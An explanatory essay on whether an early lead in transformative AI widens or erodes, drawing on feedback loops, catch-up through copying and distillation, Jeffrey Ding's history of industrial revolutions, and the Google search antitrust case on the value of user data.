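# Does an Early Lead in Transformative AI Reinforce Itself?

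## What it means for a lead to reinforce itself

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it, and the US and Chinese governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. The value of an early lead depends on whether the leader (the company or country in front) pulls further ahead or the follower (its nearest rival) catches up.

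Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, asks whether an early lead in advanced AI is self-limiting or self-reinforcing. Those who think it is self-limiting argue from economic history that rivals invest, imitate and shift resources, so a head start erodes and only the speed is in doubt. Others think a lead reinforces itself because AI may differ from earlier general-purpose technologies (those that, like electricity, are useful in nearly every sector and steadily improve) in that it can help produce its own next version.

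*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which AI systems will at some point do most AI research. The quality of a developer's AI would then determine how fast the developer progresses, so even a small lead would become insurmountable. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes what it calls the "durable lead assumption", that an early advantage in AI becomes a lasting geopolitical edge. It argues that such advantages seem to erode quickly and in several ways.

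If leads reinforce themselves, a country that delays by a year may lose a position it can never win back, but the same delay does far less harm if leads fade. The case for rushing electricity to a few enormous data centers is also stronger if leads reinforce themselves.

### Whose lead, and in what

A lead reinforces itself if its effects make it grow after the original head start has ended. Whether a lead does this depends partly on whether we treat its holder as a company or a country. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the models that have set records on its combined scale of ability. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the record passed from OpenAI to Google DeepMind and back twice, then to Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and Google DeepMind belongs to one. The lead therefore changed companies five times but stayed in the United States,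 so the same list can be used to argue that AI leads are fleeting or that they last.

A company's lead in AI is not necessarily its country's lead, because a government does not automatically control what its companies have. The US government put about $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while the company's model was supporting American military operations in Iran.

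Having the best model is also different from having the most economic or military power. Sytsma considers separately how good each side's AI is, how widely its economy uses it and how much hardware it has to run it on. Income depends on all three, so a country with slightly weaker models in many more workplaces could earn more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raise the related possibility that AI might improve rapidly at the narrow skills AI research needs but much less at the broad skills that produce economic output. A company could then lead by a wide margin on benchmarks while adding little to GDP. An AI lead may take even longer to produce military strength, if that depends mainly on having large numbers of the right weapons.

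The word "diffusion" causes confusion because it is used in two senses. Economists use it for a follower picking up what the leader knows. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses it for the spread of a technology through the firms and sectors of an economy, and argues that the country where it spreads most widely gains most. Here, "catch-up" means a follower closing the gap, and "adoption" means the spread of a technology through an economy. Catch-up shrinks the leader's lead in models, while adoption can enlarge the economic lead of whichever country manages it better, even if that country's models are second best. Segal reports that India, Japan, the European Union and other middle powers are hoping for that outcome.

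### The loops that widen a lead

In the research loop, better AI makes AI research more productive, which leads to still better AI. The complete form of this loop is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own more capable successor. The loop can operate entirely within one developer, because a company can use a model in its own research before any customer has access to it.

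In the data loop, a better product draws more users, and their behavior supplies data that improves the product. Sytsma uses a broader version, in which running AI at scale throughout an economy generates experience that makes the AI better.

Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI. In the compute loop, income from AI buys more compute, in the form of chips, data centers and electricity, which yields better AI and so more income. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the same diagram describes a whole economy, with GDP as the income, or a single firm, with its revenue as the income. They regard the effect as already self-evident for firms.

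Self-reinforcing progress does not necessarily leave a rival behind. Cunningham and colleagues study whether AI progress as a whole could keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers. That requires a 1 percent improvement in algorithms to raise the pace of further improvement by more than 1 percent, counting every feedback route. Their rough calculation puts current feedback below that level, though rising. If feedback crossed that level everywhere at once, leader and follower would both accelerate, and neither would gain time on the other. A loop favors the leader only where the leader's feedback is stronger, through a better model kept in house, users the rival cannot reach, or income the rival does not have. Loops can also stall. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that compute, energy, data, the pace of experiments and diminishing returns may each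 hold back a process that feeds on its own results.

### The forces that shrink it

Followers catch up by copying published ideas, hiring the leader's staff, stealing from the leader, or making the same discoveries independently. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that following may be easier than leading. If extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, each advance at the frontier takes more resources than the earlier advance a follower is repeating. Followers also need only ordinary customer access to the leader's model to distill it. Theft is another shortcut, since AI companies generally rank at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five means withstanding the best-resourced state attackers.

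Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, gives the counterargument in a toy model. Every project can use all public innovations plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secret innovations therefore has the most to work with, and its lead grows even though the rest of the world combined innovates much faster. Leaks, spies and sales of the technology spread those secrets to other projects. Kokotajlo doubts that they would spread ten times faster just because research had become ten times faster, since people and institutions would still be doing the leaking. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

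How quickly a follower catches up may depend on how far behind it is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models knowledge flowing from the leader as closing a fixed share of the gap each month, 10.6 percent in the worked example, so the follower gains less from it as the gap narrows. At first, a follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its progress this way. Even if the leader stopped advancing, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because the last stretch depends on its own slower research. Gan chose these inputs for illustration and did not measure them. Still, the model implies that borrowed knowledge can bring a follower close to the leader but cannot put it ahead. When OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic took the record from one another, each must therefore have been doing good research of its own.

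### One equation

A single equation can put the loops and the forces of catch-up on the same footing. Express the lead as a ratio, for instance how productive the leader's AI is compared with the follower's, and take its natural logarithm. Parity is then zero, and every doubling of the ratio adds the same amount. If the lead changes at a rate proportional to its own size, then

log gap after *t* years = initial log gap × *e*^(*kt*)

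where *k* is the yearly strength of everything that widens the lead minus everything that narrows it. Start with a leader 1.65 times ahead, which is a log gap of 0.5.

| Years elapsed | Ratio if *k* = −0.14 | Ratio if *k* = 0 | Ratio if *k* = +0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.65 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.65 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 1.65 | 40 |

The size of the head start is the same in every column. If *k* is negative, the lead shrinks, and at −0.14 the log gap halves about every five years. A positive *k* means the lead reinforces itself, and at +0.10 the log gap doubles about every seven years. Nobody has measured *k* for AI, and Sytsma uses both figures as illustrations. The positive one is for a scenario in which better AI directly speeds up its own improvement.

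The last row is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that *k* stays constant for two decades. Catch-up could well intensify as the gap widens, and Sytsma notes that modeling this would tend to turn unlimited divergence into a very large but finite gap. The equation also omits outside help. A leader with a continuing subsidy can keep widening its lead even when *k* is negative, but that lead will shrink once the subsidy stops. A growing difference in dollars or chips also does not prove that *k* is positive. If both sides double in size, the difference between them doubles while the ratio stays the same.

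### Time lag and capability gap

People usually state a lead as a time lag in months, meaning how long ago the leader had the capabilities the follower has now. A lead can also be measured as a capability gap, meaning how much less the follower's systems can do than the leader's on a given day. The two measures can change quite differently over time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is such a scale. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standardized tests, into one number, and models score higher by doing better on the harder tests. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test. A score means nothing on its own, because Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, two earlier models. Differences between scores are meaningful, and a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The index shares the faults of its benchmarks, including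 that some developers tune their models to the tests. Makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, seem to do this more, so the index may understate how far those models trail closed ones.

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. At that speed, a follower three months behind is 3.5 points behind. If progress tripled to 42 points a year and the follower stayed three months behind, the gap would grow to 10.5 points. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. If that relationship still holds, the same three-month lead would go from letting the leader complete tasks about 1.6 times as long as the follower's to letting it complete tasks more than four times as long.

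Conversely, if the gap had stayed at 3.5 points while progress tripled, the time lag would have fallen to one month. A follower can stay three months behind while falling further behind in points. Strictly speaking, a lead that widens only because everyone has sped up has not reinforced itself, since the lead did not cause the widening, but its holder is still better off.

### Decisive strategic advantage

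The strongest claim about AI leads comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient to enable their holder "to achieve complete world domination".

Kokotajlo argues that even gradual progress could produce a decisive strategic advantage. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and at several points in the last three centuries the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. If AI makes history run 10 to 100 times faster than in the industrial revolution, a lead of between three years and about four months would be equivalent to thirty years at the earlier pace. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project would get such an advantage at 30 percent or more. In his scenario, the leader's margin narrows from a year to six months.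 He equates those six months with 15 to 150 industrial-era years, but at 10 to 100 times the speed they equal 5 to 50 years, and they reach thirty only if the speedup is at least 60-fold. He presents this as an argument from historical analogy and says he is no historian.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone would get far enough ahead to dominate. Domination might require AI at level 30 against a rival at level 15, but a realistic rival would be at level 29. A state that expected to be subjugated would also have strong reasons to steal the leading model, sabotage the project or bomb the data center. If they are right, rivals would resist more strongly just as the lead approached the decisive point, and a constant *k* cannot represent that change.

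A lead can reinforce itself without coming close to this. At *k* = +0.10 the leader is 3.9 times ahead after ten years, which is enough to dominate a market and perhaps to dictate terms of trade, but not to conquer a follower with nuclear weapons. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lesser outcome, in which economic feedback widens the lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Conversely, in Kokotajlo's scenario the leader's margin in months is shrinking, but the leader might still be able to take over the world if everything else is moving fast enough.

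## The three industrial revolutions

Countries gained and lost economic leadership during earlier technological revolutions, which offer some evidence on whether being first with a technology makes a country powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Princeton University Press, 2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that being first has mattered much less than politicians and scholars assume. He studies Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, America's in the second, and Japan's failure to overtake the United States in the third, when computers spread. He finds that in each case the country that adopted a general-purpose technology most widely took or kept the economic lead.

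### Two accounts of how countries rise

Ding argues against the leading-sector account, which, as he explained to The Wire China, treats a country rather like a company with a hit product. In this account, a country invents something that no other country can match for a while, such as machinery for spinning cotton. It exports the product at monopoly prices and reinvests the profits, until other countries learn to make their own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers achieved dominance "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Reinvesting the profits is much like the compute loop, in which income from AI pays for better AI.

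Ding thinks a technology as broad as electricity is too big for one country to monopolize. Most of the benefit comes from using it in many industries, each of which has to reorganize first. In an interview, Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he gives the example of factories. Owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric dynamo but kept the shafts and belts that ran from it to every machine. The big gains in productivity came only when they gave each machine its own electric power and rearranged the factory floor. Changes like this need many competent engineers, so Ding looks to training to explain why some countries adopt faster than others. He accepts that wealth, competition between firms and common technical standards matter too.

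The two accounts make different predictions. In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, the doctoral thesis the book is based on, Ding (2021) checks these predictions against each case.

| | Leading-sector account | Ding's account |
|---|---|---|
| When the technology lifts growth | Early, while the industry is new | Decades later, once many industries use it |
| Source of the advantage | Inventing first and exporting | Using the technology more widely than rivals |
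| Where productivity rises | In a few new industries | Across much of the economy |
| Training that matters most | Top scientists and inventors | Large numbers of ordinary engineers |

### Britain: cotton and iron

Cotton is the standard example of a leading sector. After British inventors developed the spinning jenny (1764) and the water frame (1769), cotton output rose 2,200 percent between 1770 and 1815. Cotton's share of Britain's major exports rose from 1 percent in 1750 to almost 40 percent in 1801. Ding objects that this boom came too early and was too small to explain Britain's rise. Cotton's growth was slowing from the 1780s, but the Netherlands stayed richer per person than Britain until 1808, and the main upswing in British industry came after 1815. Between 1800 and 1860, cotton accounted for 43 percent of the increase in export value but only 8 percent of the increase in national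 income.

Iron fits the dates better. Cort's puddling process of 1784 made wrought iron cheap, and Britain gained by building machines from it for farming, printing, food processing and textiles, rather than by exporting it. Iron's share of manufactured exports fell from 11 percent in the mid-1790s to 2 percent twenty years later. Machine tools were still crude in 1815 and improved enormously over the next two decades, so thirty to fifty years passed between Cort's process and its main effect on growth. The steam engine took even longer. Manchester had only about 32 of them in 1800, a quarter of a century after Watt's engine came on the market, and steam made its largest contribution to British productivity after 1850.

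By one count, Britain produced 44 percent of major inventions between 1811 and 1849, twice the American share. But France was the world's center of science until the 1830s, and the Continent produced the Jacquard loom, chlorine bleaching and a continuous paper-making machine. According to a proverb of the time, a perfect thing had to be "invented in France and worked out in England".

News of inventions crossed borders easily, through patents, journals and visits to workshops. Britain banned the export of most machinery from 1780 to 1825, but smugglers took it out in parts. Practical skill in building and maintaining iron machines was much harder to copy, and usually reached the Continent only when a British engineer or artisan moved there. Ding attributes Britain's advantage to its mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures, and to similar associations that spread technical knowledge.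 By the middle of the nineteenth century, there were 1,020 of these associations, with about 200,000 members. France had far better technical universities, but through the mid-1830s only a third of graduates of the elite École Polytechnique went into the private sector. Some historians think this contrast is too harsh on France, whose middle-level technical schools also trained many mechanical engineers.

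Historians also disagree about how widely British productivity grew. Deirdre McCloskey estimated that between 1780 and 1860, 56 percent of the growth came from outside the modernized industries (textiles, iron, canals, railways and shipping). Nicholas Crafts put the figure at 27 percent, most of it from farming, which would favor the leading-sector account. Ding points out that Crafts lowered the estimate of total growth but kept McCloskey's figures for farming and the modernized industries, so the whole reduction came from the remaining industries. Crafts later conceded that those industries might have progressed more. Peter Temin's trade data also support McCloskey. Exports of other manufactures kept pace with cotton for half a century, which is unlikely if those industries were stagnant.

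Still, Ding admits that something other than iron machinery, such as financial reform, could have lifted many industries at once. He responds that almost half of patents between 1711 and 1850 involved mechanical technology, and that the metal industries had the strongest links to other industries in an 1841 table of trade between them. This is decent evidence, though his case benefits from choosing the technology with hindsight. He considered mechanization, the steam engine and the factory system, found that the last two had spread too slowly to explain Britain's rise, and credited mechanization.

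### The United States: machine tools and chemicals

Between about 1870 and 1914, the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power. Leading-sector theorists pay more attention to Germany, whose chemical industry was the most advanced in the world. American students went there for their doctorates. In a 2022 Stanford HAI interview, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race*, Ding says that Britain, France and Germany were all ahead of the United States in science and also built very sophisticated machine tools.

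American manufacturers used machine tools in more industries. The tools cut wood and metal so precisely that parts became interchangeable, and the owner of a broken rifle could replace one piece instead of buying a new gun. Makers of sewing machines, bicycles and other goods adopted the method, which became known as the American system of manufactures.

Ding again gives much of the credit to training. The Morrill Act created land-grant universities in every state to teach the "mechanical arts", and private bodies such as the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia connected engineers with industry. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany's were plentiful but learned mostly theory and had weak ties to factories.

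This case distinguishes between the two accounts better than the British one, because the best inventors and the widest users were clearly in different countries. It also shows that a lead in adoption can end. Britain had been the most mechanized country in the world, but the Americans built on its advances in machine tools and overtook it.

### The United States and Japan: making computers and using them

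In the late 1980s, a poll found that more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet threat to national security. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and important semiconductor components. According to Ding in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Japan had reached about 90 percent of America's total factor productivity (a measure of how much output an economy gets from its labor and capital) before it stalled in the 1990s.

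Ding's most convincing evidence compares industries within each country. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says Japan's productivity growth kept pace with America's in the industries that produced information technology but fell far behind in the industries that used it intensively. Japan was good at making electronics, but many of its other businesses were slow to computerize. Ding dates the contest from 1960 to the start of this century, so this revolution also took about four decades.

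Japan was short of software engineers. Its education ministry controlled the curriculum and concentrated on a few centers of excellence. American universities could set up computer science courses as they saw fit, and the United States also attracted engineers from abroad.

However, the United States led in much of the new technology as well as in its use. Microsoft and Intel dominated software and processors for personal computers, so a defender of the leading-sector account could say that America led in the sectors that mattered most. Japan's failure shows that dominating some high-technology exports is not enough, but it does not show that invention was unimportant.

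Some explanations for Japan's failure to match the American economy have little to do with technology. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of four reviews with a reply from Ding, the political scientist David Kang says he thinks Japan had too few people to catch up. He also blames Japan's unwillingness to reform for growth of less than 1 percent a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since its total GDP reached 71 percent of America's and its GDP per person about 85 percent. That is a fair answer on population, but Ding does not address reform, and he has said elsewhere that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to the stall.

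### The diffusion deficit

Ding uses the term "diffusion deficit" for a country that is good at producing innovations but bad at spreading them through its economy. In testimony to a US government commission, *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) argues that such a country is less likely to keep rising than one would expect from its patents and research spending. He diagnosed such a deficit in China.

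Ding's historical example is the Soviet Union, which did extremely well on the usual measures of innovation, such as research spending and the number of science doctorates, and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. But a 1969 CIA report he cites found that the Soviet economy lacked quick, organic ways for new techniques to spread. Central planners could direct resources into a space mission but could not get computers into use throughout the economy. Ding told ChinaTalk that the resulting stagnation ultimately led to the Soviet collapse. That explanation relies heavily on one cause, although the stagnation itself fits his theory well.

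Two statistical findings in Ding's testimony support the general idea. Michelle Alexopoulos found that later productivity tracked the spread of information about new products and processes more closely than it tracked research spending or patents. Jakob Madsen estimated that 93 percent of productivity gains in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. If that is roughly right, an inventing country's lead in ideas is difficult to keep.

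Ding also acknowledges that innovation and adoption usually go together. The country that pioneers a technology has a head start in using it, and followers may struggle without its developers' practical know-how. His cases are therefore exceptions to a common pattern, and a country with the best AI models could easily lead in adoption too.

### Electricity and military power

In *Engines of Power*, a 2023 article summarized on Ding's *Research* page, Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies may change warfare more profoundly than narrower inventions such as nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers, which are the focus of most theories of military innovation. From a case study of electricity, they conclude that the military effects are broad and delayed, and that many arrive indirectly, through higher productivity in the wider economy. Armed forces gain most when they can draw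 on a strong industrial base in the technology.

They think AI will plausibly transform armed forces in a similar way. A country with slightly better models would then gain little on the battlefield until its industry could supply AI-based equipment in quantity and its forces had learned to use it. That would make a sudden decisive strategic advantage unlikely.

Electricity could not design weapons or plan operations, though, and Ding is more cautious about military power in his testimony of the same year. He says that his argument applies less to military power than to economic growth, and that it may be right to prioritize innovation when assessing military power. He adds that a military can be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to adopt it across its branches.

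### Does AI fit the pattern?

Three cases are very few, and each has many possible explanations. Scholars have attributed Britain's industrialization to population growth, colonies, slavery and trade, among other things. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he is asking only how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did. His book includes a statistical analysis of a larger group of countries, but that analysis covers the link between software training and computerization, not whether the countries that computerize most become the leading powers.

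The reviewers found other gaps. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen wanted Ding to specify in advance which institutions spread a technology well. Otherwise we may call a training system good just because adoption followed. Ding concedes that he does not do this, and says these institutions have ranged from evening lectures to computer science degrees but served the same function. The historian Victor Seow asked who decides what counts as successful adoption, since systems that look coherent from a distance often work unevenly in practice.

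Drezner objects that the theory only works in retrospect, because nobody can reliably tell beforehand which technology will be general-purpose. Ding answers that patents offer clues. Inventors in a wide range of fields cite machine-learning patents, for example, while biotechnology patents have a narrower reach. He agrees that forecasters should be humble, since many people once expected nanotechnology to transform everything. Drezner's objection is less serious for AI than for most new technologies, because AI already has so many uses.

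The speed of adoption is a bigger problem. Ding told Stanford HAI in 2022 that if AI resembles its predecessors, its effect on national productivity might not appear until the 2050s, four decades after the deep-learning advances of the 2010s. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed him for ChinaTalk, suggested that adoption could go faster this time because the United States already has a nationally integrated economy and a large venture capital industry. AI also reaches users through computers and networks they already have, whereas electricity needed new power stations and wiring. If adoption takes ten years instead of forty, Ding could still be right about who gains most, but followers would have much less time to catch up.

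People came up with the improvements to every technology in Ding's cases, even when they used machine tools to make better machine tools or computers to design new computers. Wei and Solingen asked whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and might drive its own spread. Ding's reply to the reviews doesn't address that question, but he had discussed a similar one with Economic Innovation Group in December 2024. He said it was reasonable to think that AI might differ by helping to develop better AI. He still expected adoption to be slow and "a little messier", because people would have to monitor the systems and organizations would have to adapt.

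The research loop can run inside a single company, so that company's models could pull away from its rivals' even if Ding is right that the rest of the economy will adopt AI slowly. His history is good evidence about how countries turn technology into economic power, but much weaker evidence about whether one developer's models will keep getting further ahead.

Ding has kept to his position. In his October 2025 reply to the reviewers, he wrote that the United States is well placed to win the race to adopt AI, but that its policymakers are fixated on stopping advanced innovations from leaking to China. He urged them not to turn away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers. In December 2025 he discussed the AI race on *Who will win the AI race?*, a Good Authority podcast episode whose summary describes the race, in his view, as "less about innovation than implementation".

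That advice assumes that engineers will remain scarce and necessary. When Economic Innovation Group asked whether AI might require other skills, Ding accepted that using AI agents could come to depend mostly on communicating well with them. Better models might also do much of the work of fitting AI into businesses. In Ding's three cases, mechanics, mechanical engineers and programmers did that work for earlier technologies. If models did it, the country with the best ones would also find adoption easier, and inventing first would matter more than it did for iron, machine tools or computers.

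## Web search and the advantage of user data

Google Search is the best-studied case of a lead that may rest on a data loop. Google has about 90 percent of the global market. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, describe two explanations for this share. Antitrust authorities attribute it to Google's store of user data and to the contracts that make Google the default search engine. Google says that people prefer its results and that extra data improves them only modestly.

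### How clicks improve a search engine

A search engine visits web pages and stores what it finds in an index. When someone types a query, the engine scores the matching pages and lists the best ones. It then records which result the person clicked and whether they came straight back to try another. If most people skip the top result and settle on the third, the engine can move the third up for the next person.

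Google's Navboost system works like "a giant table" of queries and clicks, according to testimony quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), which heard the antitrust case against Google. Navboost uses 13 months of clicks, and Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as many. User behavior also helps Google interpret misspellings and decide which pages to revisit and how often.

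The first clicks on a query improve its results the most. Suppose that 60 percent of people who search for a phrase prefer page A and 40 percent prefer page B. After ten clicks, A is ahead about 63 percent of the time. After 100 clicks, it is ahead about 97 percent of the time, and another thousand would hardly improve the order. But a phrase that one person types each week takes two years to collect 100 clicks. A search engine with a tenth of the users would need twenty years, and by then the pages would have changed.

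Better methods can partly replace click data. Google's RankEmbed model matches queries with pages by meaning, so it can find a good page even if the query lacks some of the right words. It gives better results than earlier ranking models after training on a hundredth of the data, and it particularly helped with rare queries. But it still learns partly from Google's own search logs.

### Experiments with more and less data

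*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on Cliqz, a small German search engine, that separated the effect of user data from that of the algorithm. In April 2020, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and ran 5,000 queries with 12 different amounts of its click data, from 0.1 percent to all of it. Assessors then rated Cliqz's results for 493 of the queries, along with Google's and Bing's, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

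For popular queries, Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's and stopped improving once it used about 20 percent of its data. For rare queries, which made up 74 percent of traffic, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all of its data.

However, these phrases were "rare" among the users whose searches Cliqz could see, who together typed each one about once a week. A larger search engine would receive many of them often enough to learn from them. The experiment also can't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with more data, because it only had its own. Cliqz announced soon afterwards that it was closing.

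*Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2024) describes an experiment in China with a company whose search engine used the market leader's autocomplete suggestions. The company randomly varied access to them among more than 2 million users over 108 days. Without the leader's suggestions, the click rate on suggestions fell by 4.6 percent. That loss reflects the leader's technology as well as its data, because the company had been receiving finished suggestions.

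Bing, a much bigger follower than Cliqz, seems to have less to gain from more data. Allcott and colleagues estimate from Bing's internal logs that each doubling of data adds about the same amount to its click-through rate, a standard measure of how relevant results are. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise the rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. If Google has about 16 times as much data as Bing, as the Navboost comparison implies, each doubling adds only about a third of a percentage point. Allcott and colleagues warn that this estimate needs strong assumptions and is more speculative than their other findings.

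### Defaults, habit and money

For a data loop to keep going, better results must also win users. Allcott and colleagues tested this on 2,354 desktop users. They asked some Google users to choose a search engine and helped them change the setting, but only 1.2 percent moved to Bing. They offered others $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58 percent accepted. When those people then had to choose for themselves, a third stayed with Bing, and most of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected.

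Another group accepted $10 to make Bing their default search engine for two days, and nobody told them to switch back afterward. Two months later, 46 percent were still using it. Some had come to prefer it, while others had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered to.

The researchers also made Bing worse for some users by reversing the order of its results. People noticed the drop in quality, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall could be chance, though the true loss could be as large as 9 points, and two weeks may be too short for a search engine to lose its reputation. Still, if such a large drop in quality drives away so few people, a slight improvement probably won't attract many.

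Allcott and colleagues used these findings to simulate the American desktop market, where Bing starts with 11 percent.

| Simulated change | Effect on Bing's share |
|---|---|
| Google shares its click and query data | Almost none |
| Chrome users choose a search engine at installation | Up 1.3 points |
| No switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs about quality | Up 13 points |
| Bing is the default at first, and users choose later | Up 15 points |
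| Bing is the default on every browser | Up 39 points |

Defaults therefore matter far more than data in this model, mainly because Google's users never find out what Bing is like. But making Bing the default everywhere would cost consumers about $73 each a year, because many would end up with a search engine they like much less.

Google spends $26 billion a year to be the default search engine. In 2020 it projected that it would lose 60 to 80 percent of its searches on Apple's mobile devices if Apple replaced it as the default. Neeva, a well-funded startup, built its own index and relied heavily on AI to rank results, but it could not become the default on any major browser and failed for lack of regular users. Google's advertising income pays for defaults, which bring in more searches and more advertising income, and this loop would work even if Google learned nothing from clicks.

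### The order to share Google's data

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. In his view, exclusive contracts had brought Google more queries, which gave it more data and better results. In September 2025, he ordered Google to share some of that data and wrote that this would "narrow the scale gap" (Fortune, 2025).

Each qualifying competitor will get a single snapshot of basic information from Google's index, including the addresses of pages, when Google last visited them and how likely they are to be spam. Competitors must still visit and process the pages themselves. Mehta excluded Google's quality scores, which come more from engineering than from user data, and limited the index data to one snapshot partly so that competitors could not keep relying on Google's work. Google must also share records of searches and clicks. Momentic,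 a marketing company, reads the ruling as requiring Google to share these records only a couple of times.

The head of DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, testified that click data would speed up its work by years. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Cliqz experiment also suggests that a small search engine could learn a lot from rare queries. It is more doubtful that better results would win DuckDuckGo many users.

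Google appealed in January 2026, objecting to sharing data with competitors including OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). The Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February, seeking tougher measures. In May, Mehta declined to pause the order immediately. The sharing was still months away, and he said the license terms, privacy safeguards and list of eligible competitors were "far from established", according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*.

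The states also want the appeals court to ban payments for default positions. They argue that Google can otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. In October, Google asked the same court to throw out the monopoly finding. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides requested a hearing as early as December 9.

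### When learning from users protects a leader

*Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models competition between firms that improve their products by learning from customers. In across-user learning, a firm pools its customers' data, so one person's clicks improve another person's results. In within-user learning, the product gets better for the person who supplied the data, as when a music service learns a listener's taste.

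Across-user learning can create a network effect, in which each customer benefits from the presence of others. Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, argue that this effect is usually weaker than an ordinary network effect and less likely to lock customers in. A social network is useless to someone whose friends are all elsewhere, but a search engine with few users can still answer most common questions. Within-user learning protects a firm by discouraging existing customers from leaving, since a competitor would start with no data about them.

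How well data protects a leader also depends on how much data each firm already has, what customers expect and the shape of the learning curve. Suppose that data adds *b* × ln(data) to quality, which is roughly the shape that Allcott and colleagues found for Bing. Then

leader's advantage = *b* × ln(leader's data ÷ follower's data)

If both firms double their data, the advantage stays the same. It grows only if better quality wins the leader a rising share of users, and that effect looks weak in search. If instead the curve flattens completely, as it did for Cliqz's popular queries, the advantage disappears once the follower has enough data to reach the flat part.

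Other economists are more pessimistic about followers. Klein and colleagues describe a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which more user data makes innovation cheaper. The leader can then copy a follower's improvement for less than the follower paid to make it, so investors don't back followers. But Google was once a follower, and it overtook Yahoo, the leading search engine of the 1990s. One of Google's main early innovations, PageRank, judged pages by the links between them, so it didn't require many users.

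### From search to AI models

Google's enormous store of search data has not given it a clear lead in AI. Developers train a base model mostly on text from the web and then refine it for particular tasks. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google does not use clicks and queries to train its base Gemini models. Google had considered it but decided the benefits weren't worth the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies didn't train base models on such data either.

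Google uses some search data to refine the model that writes the AI summaries in its search results, but the trial did not establish how much this helps. Mehta found that the Gemini app had no distinct advantage over other chatbots in factual accuracy, and that nobody had shown that Google's search data improved its AI answers. This is decent evidence that a lead in one kind of user data does not automatically carry over to AI, but weaker evidence about the data that AI companies collect from their own products.

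Search data is more useful when a chatbot looks things up. OpenAI aimed to answer 80 percent of queries from its own index, and its witness described how hard it is to answer the remaining 20 percent, which often depend on obscure pages. Chatbots struggle with rare queries, as Cliqz did.

AI developers can also learn from how people use their models. Users rate answers, rephrase questions when the answer doesn't address them, and give up on conversations that are going badly. This behavior is often less informative than a click in a search engine. Someone who opens a page and stays there has probably found what they wanted, but someone who asks a chatbot a medical question may be happy with a wrong answer.

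Coding agents, which write and run software for their users, can provide a clearer signal because the program either passes its tests or fails, and the programmer either keeps the change or discards it. Customers also bring problems that the AI company might never have thought of, such as repairing an old, poorly understood payroll system. If user data is giving any AI company a self-reinforcing lead, coding is a likely place to find it.

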